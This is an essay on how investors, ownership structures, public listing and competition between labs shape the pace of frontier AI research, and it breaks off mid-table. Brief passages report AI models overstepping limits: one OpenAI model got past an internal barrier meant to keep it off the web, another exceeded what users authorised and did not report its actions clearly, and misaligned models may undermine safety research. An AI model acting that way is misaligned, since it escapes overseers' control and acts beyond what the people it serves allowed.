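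In 2017 an OpenAI system beat a top professional at the video game Dota 2. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) recounts testimony about what followed. Altman said Musk was impressed and wanted to find much more capital. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, said the victory started the discussion about creating a for-profit company. "To make progress in AI, you need a big computer," he told the jury.

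Musk wrote to his co-founders in 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough to compete with Google. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he added. He tried to bring OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, but the other leaders resisted and he left. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

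Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at Microsoft were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims at the time. Microsoft still invested in OpenAI, partly because it wanted to compete with Google in AI research.

Musk's lawyers relied heavily on Brockman's personal journal. In 2017, while the founders were arguing about OpenAI's future, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman testified his stake was now worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

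Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year deadline. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims, so the court never decided what had motivated the founders.

One interpretation is that OpenAI needed the money to achieve its aim. Musk's 2018 email is good evidence for this because he had no reason at the time to help OpenAI defend itself later, though he may have exaggerated the cost to make joining Tesla look necessary. Sutskever's account also supports this interpretation, but he gave it years later, after his own shares had made him rich.

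The other reading is that money displaced the aim. The journal shows that one founder was thinking about a personal fortune at the time, but not that he would otherwise have wanted a different structure, or that the other founders thought the same way. The size of the stakes is harder for OpenAI to justify. Investors needed some prospect of a return, and researchers needed shares if OpenAI was to outbid Google for them, but it is hard to see why the plan required a founder to own $30 billion. Nobody in 2017 could have expected the shares to become so valuable, though.

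OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares in October 2025. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made part of its funding conditional on a restructuring, so the founders could not have kept the original limits without giving up some of the money.

The change of form sped up OpenAI's research, though it is harder to judge whether the founders wanted AI, wealth or both. Microsoft built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, on Microsoft's machines. Donations of the size OpenAI had received before would probably not have paid for both this work and what followed.

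### What different owners let a lab refuse

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that make large profits from advertising, so their researchers don't need to persuade outside investors to pay for each new model. If the parent company's leaders approve, researchers can work for years on something that earns nothing, but they have little power to refuse those leaders. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group.

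The founders of Meta and Google can outvote other shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of those at Google's parent, Alphabet. Meta has lost more than $60 billion on virtual reality and related products since 2020, despite complaints from shareholders. Founder control protects slow and unprofitable research, but it also lets a founder spend far more on AI than other shareholders would like. It could therefore make research faster or slower, depending on what the founder wants.

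OpenAI's foundation appoints the board of the company that does the research. When Delaware's attorney general allowed the 2025 restructuring, one condition was that directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A committee of the foundation can also stop the release of a model, which on paper is an unusually strong power. However, when OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to leave and he was back within five days. The foundation also can't cover a loss of $10.9 billion in a quarter, so even if it turns down a particular investor, the company still needs money from others.

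Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. A company of the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic says the shares of its "strategic business partners" mostly carry no votes. Outside shareholders therefore cannot replace the board or force a sale.

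Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives directors a defence if they choose safety over profit, but doesn't require them to do so. Only shareholders can sue if directors balance these interests badly.

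The trust may be weaker than its right to elect directors suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. If so, the trust's powers are presumably among the few matters on which employees' special shares carry votes. The trust could then restrain the founders only while a good part of the staff agreed with it, and the staff own many of the shares that would lose value as a result.

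None of these voting rules protects Anthropic from its suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing power, own stakes in it, compete with it and buy its products. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes Anthropic's warning that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". A supplier with no vote could slow Anthropic's research by delivering chips late. To reduce this dependence, Anthropic has begun leasing its own data centres, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Forlini lists Google and Amazon among the potential sources of infrastructure finance, so Anthropic could still depend on them to some extent.

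### What Anthropic told investors about automated research

Before a company sells shares to the public, it has to publish a prospectus describing its business and its risks. Shareholders can sue over a risk that the company left out, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. The fact that a prospectus lists a risk therefore doesn't show how seriously the company's leaders take it.

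*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". The company warned that misaligned models, which pursue something other than what their developers intended, could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models. It also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the November amendment, Anthropic also warned that it might soon cross its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which according to Rijo would trigger extra safety rules.

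Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan in which Anthropic's core business strategy is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. He also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The passages that Nolan and Rijo quote support only part of this reading. They show that automation is well under way and that Anthropic expects more of it, but they describe it as a source of danger and don't predict that Anthropic will lose without it. Mowshowitz read the 318-page prospectus closely, so he may be relying on other passages. Even then, a warning that the business could suffer if it fell behind in automation would be weaker than a claim that it will lose.

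If Mowshowitz is right, automating research would be both the quickest way to transformative AI and the way to keep customers, so the prospectus does little to separate incentives from aims.

Anthropic's calls for restraint are some evidence that its stated aim matters to its leaders, but not that the aim slows the company down. In June 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, two of its staff, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, wrote that Claude now produced more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic urged the whole industry to pause. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless others do too. A proposal that binds Anthropic only if it also binds its competitors is easy to make. Still, a company interested only in its share price would have little reason to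 ask for a rule that might sharply reduce its growth.

### What going public does to research

Anthropic sold its first public shares on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported that the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each came to about $81 billion, the largest public offering on record. The prospectus provided for existing shareholders to sell some of the shares, so not all of the money went to Anthropic.

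The best evidence on how a stock market listing affects research is *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), by the economist Shai Bernstein. He compared about 1,500 innovative American companies that completed a listing between 1985 and 2003 with about 320 that filed for one and then withdrew. Comparing companies before and after they list would be misleading, because companies tend to list just after a success and their research would often have become less impressive even if they had stayed private.

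Companies that withdraw their filings to go public may differ from those that go ahead, so Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing to estimate the effect of listing. A fall in the index makes a company more likely to withdraw, but a two-month fall should have little direct effect on the quality of its research over the following five years. The estimates therefore reflect companies whose decision to list depended on these movements.

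Going public had no clear effect on the number of patents, but it reduced the average number of citations per patent by about 40%. Inventors at newly listed companies were about 18% more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less-cited patents. The companies made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying other firms, along with their patents. Going public seems to have led companies to do less original research themselves and buy more of it from others.

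Founder control should weaken part of this effect. One explanation for the decline is that managers of listed companies avoid risky projects because they could lose their jobs after a bad year. Bernstein found a smaller decline where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela chairs the board, and public shareholders can't remove either of them. A fall in the share price would still hurt them, since shares help to pay researchers and raise capital, but it wouldn't put their jobs at risk in the same way.

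The founders' votes do not stop newly rich researchers from leaving. Anthropic's staff sold few shares before the listing, so many can turn most of their wealth into cash for the first time in late 2026 and 2027, as the restrictions on sales end. If Bernstein's result carries over, departures should become visible during 2027. Anthropic is hiring so quickly that the departures might hardly affect its headcount, but losing a few of the people who choose the experiments could have a disproportionate effect.

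There are good reasons to doubt that the 40% figure applies to Anthropic. Most of the companies Bernstein studied were far smaller, and they patented their discoveries, which frontier labs often don't. Citations are also a poor measure of speed. A lab that gave up exploratory research for quick product improvements might move faster for a year or two after going public.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

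Anthropic listed in the kind of falling market that Bernstein used to explain why companies withdraw their listings. It filed on 26 October. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Anthropic still went ahead two weeks later. Its total commitments, mostly for computing, rose from $895.4 billion in its 2 November filing to $900.9 billion in its 10 November filing, though it had probably negotiated the additions before the fall.

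Its share price has been erratic since. Fortune reported that the price dropped below $83 within a week and was about 45% above that by 4 December. Anthropic's research can't have changed that much in between. If managers had tried to match the pace of research to the share price, they would have had to speed up and slow down several times in a month.

Anthropic could continue for some time without new investors. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing, nearly twice the payments it has committed to make in the year to September 2027. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Kabir reports a net loss of $104 billion for the same period, but Mowshowitz attributes most of the first half's loss to revaluing notes that convert into shares, after the shares rose in value. A long slump would begin to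 matter around 2028, when its yearly payments are much larger.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. It was losing about $3.6 billion a month in the third quarter, and The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualised revenue hardly changed during October and November. If investors stopped funding those losses, it would have to use up its reserves, raise prices or cut spending. Research would be tempting to cut because, unlike serving customers, it brings in no revenue that month.

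Google and Meta can pay for research from their profits, but they also depend on financial markets. In November, the Bank of England warned that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters. Higher borrowing costs would make these companies build fewer data centres, which could also affect Anthropic because it rents much of its computing power from them.

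The autumn fall was too short to show how far research depends on investors. Labs were using chips they had ordered months or years earlier, so even a complete stop in new funding would have changed little by December. If one lab ran out of money, its competitors could take over some of its chips and staff. Progress in the best available capability would then slow by less than the failed lab's share of spending, unless investors lost confidence in all the labs at once.

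## How competition between labs changes their speed

A lab with secure funding may still hurry because another lab could reach the same result first. Economists have studied this pressure since the 1970s with models of patent races, in which several firms look for the same invention and only the first gets the patent. In the standard models, competing firms spend more on research than they would if they could agree on a budget, and they finish sooner.

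### Patent races

Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) sets out the basic model of a research race. Each firm decides at the start how much to spend. With a bigger budget, success comes sooner on average, but the exact date is random.

Suppose two firms want a patent worth $100 billion and discount future money at 10% a year. A firm with a budget of $12.5 billion takes an average of two years to succeed, and it needs four times that budget to halve the wait. If the firms compete, each spends about $12.4 billion, and one of them succeeds after an average of one year. If they set their budgets together, each spends $3.4 billion, the average wait is 1.9 years, and their combined profit is $77 billion instead of $66 billion.

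Each firm overspends because an extra billion dollars both brings the invention forward and shifts some of the chance of winning from its rival to itself. The firm counts both effects as gains, but for the two firms together it makes no difference which of them wins. The contest for the prize is the part of competition in which a firm gains only by arriving before its rivals.

In Loury's model, each firm spends less when more firms join, although the invention tends to arrive sooner because more firms are looking for it. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, so that firms pay for research as they go and stop once somebody wins, rather than committing the money at the start. Each firm then spends more when rivals join. Labs do some of both, since they order computing power years in advance but pay salaries every month.

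*Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, analyses a race in which firms can see each other's progress. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and both make more as the gap between them narrows. The theory therefore predicts the most effort when labs are nearly level, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in September 2026, when their best models were two points apart on Epoch AI's index. It also predicts that labs further behind will reduce their effort, but Moonshot does not seem to have done so. This may be because a lab in third place can still sell a cheaper model, whereas the runner-up in a patent race gets nothing.

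### Gan's model of an AI race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a danger that ordinary patent races lack. A catastrophe caused by any one lab's AI destroys the value of every lab.

In Gan's model, three labs race through a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capabilities research. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a lab that cuts its capabilities share from 50% to 25% takes only four months longer to finish, 22 months instead of 18.

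Some of the danger comes from running a capable model and some from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research at the usual rate removes about 64% of the hazard at every later stage. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each stage, but it also spends longer at that stage. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge lowers risk more than the extra time raises it, so delay reduces risk overall.

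Each lab tries to maximise

U = e<sup>−H</sup> × e<sup>−rT</sup> × (B + pW)

H is the total hazard that the three labs create during the takeoff, and e<sup>−H</sup> is the chance that the takeoff causes no catastrophe. T is the number of months until the lab arrives, and r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month. B is the value of a surviving lab, whoever wins. W is the prize for commercial leadership, and p is the lab's chance of winning it. Gan sets W at three times B, so with three labs the prize is half of the industry's final value.

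The earlier a lab arrives compared with its rivals, the more likely it is to win. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

Suppose one of three evenly matched labs considers arriving a month later. Discounting reduces its payoff by 0.25%. Its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 31.7%, which lowers its payoff by another 2.5%. Gan calls the cut in the hazard from a month's delay at all three labs the value of a month. One lab's delay achieves only a third of that cut, so it is worthwhile only if the value of a month is more than three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

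If speed did not affect who won, each lab would lose only the 0.25% from discounting, and a value of 0.75% would be enough to make it wait. A common rule that set the same research share for every lab would lower the threshold further, to 0.25%, because the labs would weigh the whole reduction in hazard against discounting. In symbols, N racing labs settle where the value of a month equals

Nr + κ(N − 1)w

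where κ is the strength of the contest (0.075 a month) and w is the prize's share of the industry's final value (one half). With three labs, Nr is 0.75% and the contest supplies the remaining 7.5%.

These percentages measure hazard. A hazard of H corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. In the main scenario H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%. Lowering H by 0.083 reduces the probability to just under 73%.

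| | Research share of computing power | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts its rivals' losses as its own | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

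The 37-month figure comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are Gan's own. Removing the reward for arriving first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If the labs already counted one another's losses, removing it would close only 39% of the original gap. The reward and the labs' disregard for one another's losses multiply each other's effects, because a lab that bears a third of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for the same gain. Averaged over the two orders in which these pressures can be removed, the reward accounts for 65% of the gap.

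### How much of the result is assumed

Gan assumed that racing labs would devote 50% of their computing power to research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make this share the labs' best choice. The 7.5% is therefore partly a residual that captures whatever discounting and shared hazard leave unexplained. If real labs hurry because investors expect growth, staff enjoy the work or leaders underestimate the danger, that hurry appears in the model as an effect of the contest.

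The assumed danger of 75% matters most. It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters offered it as a judgement. When Gan lowers it to 25%, the value of a month at the same research share falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. The contest then has to supply only about 1% a month, so a year's head start would raise a lab's odds by about 12% instead of multiplying them by 2.5. The labs behave the same way in both versions, so one cannot infer the strength of the contest from their speed without knowing how dangerous they think the race is.

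If the assumed danger is below about 12%, discounting and shared hazard are more than enough to explain the 50% share without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Gan reasonably argues that the figure for a fast takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. But in this model a lab's behaviour depends on how much danger its leaders believe there is, and some of them may well believe it is 10%.

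The fit also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months. A short takeoff concentrates the same total danger in fewer months, so each extra month at a given stage is more dangerous and delay reduces the danger less. A lab whose rivals chose 50% would then do better either to nearly stop or to race at full speed, and no strength of contest makes 50% its best choice. Competition still matters in a short takeoff. If the contest keeps its original strength, labs race harder, at 95%. The median forecasts Gan cites for this period range from 9 to 18 months, so the headline comparison does not cover the shorter ones.

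The labs' calculations leave out customers. A lab that puts 95% of its computing power into research and 5% into safety has none left to serve them. A lab in Anthropic's position, with $70.7 billion of computing bills due within a year, could not do that for long. The common rule, by contrast, lets labs do almost no research for 69 months while their computing power doubles every six months, growing by a factor of about 2,900. Investors have paid for that kind of growth because they expected better models, and it is hard to see why they would keep paying if better models hardly ever came.

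The result also depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the strength of the contest cuts the racing share from 50% to 8% and lengthens the takeoff to 29 months, while doubling it pushes labs to the 95% limit. The direction of the result is therefore much more certain than its size. Labs that gain by arriving early and bear only part of the danger will go faster than they would jointly choose, but the gap between 18 and 69 months is not an estimate of how much competition has sped up real research.

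### More rivals

In Gan's main scenario, labs devote more of their computing power to research and move faster when there are more of them. Two labs devote 11% and take 28 months, while four or five devote the maximum of 95% and take under 15 months. This scenario assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs, so each lab is responsible for a smaller part of it as more labs join. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, the research share can fall as labs join, although the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

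*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

Because chips are scarce, a fixed pool may be a more realistic assumption for them than Gan's, in which every new lab brings its own. But splitting the pool could slow research in a way that neither model includes. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale, five labs, each with a fifth of the chips, may learn less than one lab with all of them, because none of the five can run the largest experiments and several will repeat the same smaller ones.

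Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which every firm races even though each expects a net loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab loses 100 in a catastrophe whether or not it races, and gains 100 by winning. If it stays out, the chance of catastrophe is 40%, so its expected loss is 40. If it joins as the fourth competitor, the chance rises to 45%, but it also has a one in four chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss is then about 31, so it does better by joining, though it would have preferred that nobody raced.

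Competitive pressure may explain why some leaders of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* says that, in the model, these leaders also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to keep up. A lab's call for common rules is therefore weak evidence that it is motivated by the public interest.

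Rivals abroad make common rules harder to write. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the United States and China as players who each lose if the other moves first, to explain why both are accelerating investment while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. A rule that covered only American labs would leave out the Chinese lab Moonshot, whose best model was less than ten points behind OpenAI's.

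### When restraint can last

In Gan's model, if one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound all three labs. But the labs in the model choose their share once and keep to it, so none of them can offer to slow down if the others do, or threaten to speed up if they don't.

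*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing AI, each of which can change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Suppose that a firm's profit grows at 50% a year when it runs at full speed, that a rival at full speed shrinks it at 45% a year, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If only one firm slows to the pace of safety, it gives up growth of 25% a year. If both slow down, each gets back 22.5% because its rival is slower too, so the net loss is only 2.5%. Assume also that outpacing safety carries the same annual risk however far ahead the firms are. When that risk is below 2.5%, the firms race, because even a joint slowdown would reduce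 profit growth by more than it reduces risk. When it is above 25%, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival never does. Between those two levels, either a race or a joint slowdown can last.

In that middle range, both firms would be better off pacing themselves, but neither can bring this about alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Pacing can hold because both know that a breach would restart the race. The risk here is to the firms' own profits, so they can show this restraint without caring about anyone else.

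A firm also has to see what its rival is doing. Labs use new models internally before they release them, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the longer this gap lasts, the more tempting it is to cheat, because a firm that secretly speeds up has a lasting lead by the time its rival finds out. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the gap is shorter than a critical length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators such as METR inside the labs could shorten the gap.

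The three models disagree about how rivals respond when one lab holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. With four labs, the threshold rises to eight times. Unilateral restraint is therefore more likely to backfire when there are more labs. In February 2026, Anthropic, which has at least four serious competitors, dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

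Gan finds that the race would also stop if every lab published its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, know-how spreads with a delay, but its spread still shortens the time a lead is valuable. If this theory is right, leaks should make labs somewhat less eager to be first, though nobody has measured whether they do.

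### How labs respond to rivals' launches

There is good evidence from biology that competition speeds up research. *Race to the Bottom* (2025), by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, examines scientists who work out the structures of proteins, using a public database that includes objective measures of quality. Structures that looked likely to lead to prominent papers attracted more competing teams, which finished them sooner but did them less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition caused it. These scientists were competing for credit, not for large sums of money.

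The evidence on AI labs consists mostly of individual episodes. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red" after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and had moved several teams onto AI products. Three years later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had declared a code red after Google launched Gemini 3, and had postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT.

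In both episodes, a company changed its projects because of a rival, but they are weaker evidence about the pace of research. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after Altman's memo, so it must have done nearly all the work before he wrote it. The memo also moved people towards improving an existing product, which may have taken some of them away from research that takes longer.

Labs' announcements can also mislead about whether a rival has sped them up. When DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini within days, but it had said in December that it planned to do so around the end of January, so DeepSeek probably didn't affect the timing.

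Several AI labs released models within days of each other in September 2026. *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), relays a CNBC report that Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models on a Tuesday, Meta and Google released new models on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. Altman said that all the labs were speeding up, partly because everyone was back from their summer holidays. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other later that month.

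Some clustering of launch dates would happen by chance. If two labs each released something once a month on a random working day, they would have a 44% chance of launching on the same day at least once in a year. Holidays, conferences and the arrival of new chips can also lead labs to launch at similar times without any rivalry. A convincing test would need the labs' original planned launch dates, which they don't publish. Even if rivalry explains the clusters, a company that holds a finished model until a competitor's launch day delays its announcement without changing the speed of its research.

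OpenAI delayed one launch despite close competition. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁卡尔, 2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra just before its developer conference on 29 September 2026. The model did much better on complex reasoning, but fell short of OpenAI's standards for doing only what users had authorised and for telling them clearly what it had done. At or around the conference, OpenAI offered an agent called Dots, which keeps working while its user is offline, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a model that came close to Astra on coding and computer use at a fifth of the price.

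The theory of racing allows for this. Some analysts thought the delay was good business, because a model that exceeded its authority inside a bank could expose OpenAI to large claims and lose it the trust of its biggest customers. The delay was also to the release, and nothing suggests that OpenAI stopped its research. By November, Epoch AI's staff were testing the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The White House accord

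On the day of that conference, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord asks each company for internal controls that monitor what its models can do, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Dario Amodei called it "a start".

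The voluntary White House AI safety accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast labs work. It may not change safety practice much either. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of its measures, and that OpenAI had recently disclosed that one of its models had got past an internal barrier meant to keep it off the web.

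In Gan's model the accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from arriving early as it did before, but it might make the race safer. If audits led every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, because a safer race makes speed less risky. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4%. Some rebound in research is plausible, but its size is doubtful, since at those shares the labs again have no computing power left for customers.

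The outside auditors could matter more than Gan allows. If they told each lab what its competitors were building, no lab could speed up unnoticed for as long, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model that can lead labs to hold back together instead of racing. But the accord does not require auditors to publish their results, and rivals would learn nothing from an auditor who reported only to the company's own board.

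The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards, but agreeing on speed there would be risky under American competition law, because a court could treat an agreement to develop more slowly as an agreement to restrict output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of a case may deter labs from cooperating, and lists a joint pause among the forms of cooperation that clearer law could help. Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon supported the idea, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The accord they or their companies signed that month still allows each of them to develop as fast as before.

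### What racing shows about motives

The prize in Gan's model could be profit, fame or the power to decide what the most capable AI is used for. The equations represent the prize only by its size relative to everything else the lab has at stake, so a lab's research share does not show which of these it wants.

Labs with different motives might still treat their rivals differently. A lab that wanted money would race just as hard against any competitor that threatened its sales. A lab that wanted AI to turn out well would have less reason to beat a competitor it trusted, because that competitor's victory would be almost as good as its own. OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI has not publicly applied the promise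 to any rival. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the schism between OpenAI and Anthropic for the race towards more powerful models. If that is right, distrust between people with similar stated aims may drive the two labs as much as revenue does.

Concern about catastrophe can slow a lab down or speed it up. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to keep to a safe pace if they also cared about harm to others. But suppose a lab thinks its own AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it took its time and 15% if it hurried, and that hurrying would raise its chance of arriving first from 50% to 80%. If it puts the danger from its rival's AI at 30%, hurrying lowers the overall risk from 20% to 18%, but if it puts that danger at 20%, hurrying raises the overall risk from 15% to 16%. Even a lab with no interest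 in money would therefore race against a competitor it considered reckless, and if the competitor thought the same of it, both would hurry.

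## How labs are managed: computing power, promotion, measurement and secrecy

Investors and rivals can make a frontier lab spend more, but the lab still has many more ideas than it can test at full scale. Its managers therefore affect the pace of research by deciding which ideas get computing power. They also affect it by deciding which results count as success, who gets promoted and what staff may tell outsiders.

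### From an idea to a large training run

Calvin French-Owen worked as an engineer at OpenAI for about a year from May 2024. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), he recalls that when he asked about the plan for the next quarter soon after he arrived, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though OpenAI introduced one later. Researchers picked their own problems and tried their ideas in small experiments first. Managers steered them mostly by interesting them in a particular problem, and often nobody took on problems that seemed boring or already solved.

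French-Owen is a more reliable source on OpenAI's product teams, where he worked, than on its research. He had left the company when he wrote, so he had less reason to flatter it, but he said he might go back.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, knows the research well, but he also has to recruit for it. In a podcast interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), he said that he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, rank about 300 projects every one to two months and allocate computing power accordingly. The research organisation had about 500 people, fewer than two per project. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on computing power for research and development in 2025, or roughly $18 million per person. It is not surprising that people attempt what Chen called "backroom deals" to get chips.

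By June 2026 OpenAI's leaders were directing more of the research themselves. Chen said in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026) that each research group contributes three to five large bets to the company's plan, and he named three groups, which would make nine to 15 bets in all. Leaders assign large blocks of computing power to these bets, and managers get smaller pools to allocate as they like, so a researcher whose idea isn't in the plan can still test it if a manager provides the computing power.

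OpenAI's work on reasoning models shows why leaders matter. Chen recalled colleagues asking why the company should try something new when its existing way of training worked so well. Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever pushed for the project anyway, and it led to o1. Chen was describing a success he shared in, so his account is little help in judging how often leaders push for ideas that fail.

The system depends on small experiments being informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 100 units of computing power and ten ideas, one of which works. A small test uses 2 units and a full-scale test uses 40. If the lab picks two ideas at random for full-scale tests, it has a 20% chance of finding the good one. If it runs small tests on all ten first, it still has enough computing power for two full-scale tests. It will always find the good idea if the small tests reliably place it in the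 top two, but if small results don't predict full-scale results, its chance is still 20%.

### Where the computing power goes

Chen also said that OpenAI uses more computing power for exploration than for training the models it releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which provides an outside check on this claim, estimates that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released, a broader category than exploration.

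Denain and Wu could make similar estimates for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both published their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the cost of each final run from the number of arithmetic operations behind the released model. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations takes about 1.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 if the chips work at a quarter of their top speed. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $2.2 million. At the speeds and prices Denain and Wu think likely, the same run could cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

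The table combines these results with Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic and the Chinese companies and estimates of OpenAI's spending. The figures for final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai cover slightly different periods from the other figures in their rows.

| | R&D compute | Compute for customers | R&D share of the two | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
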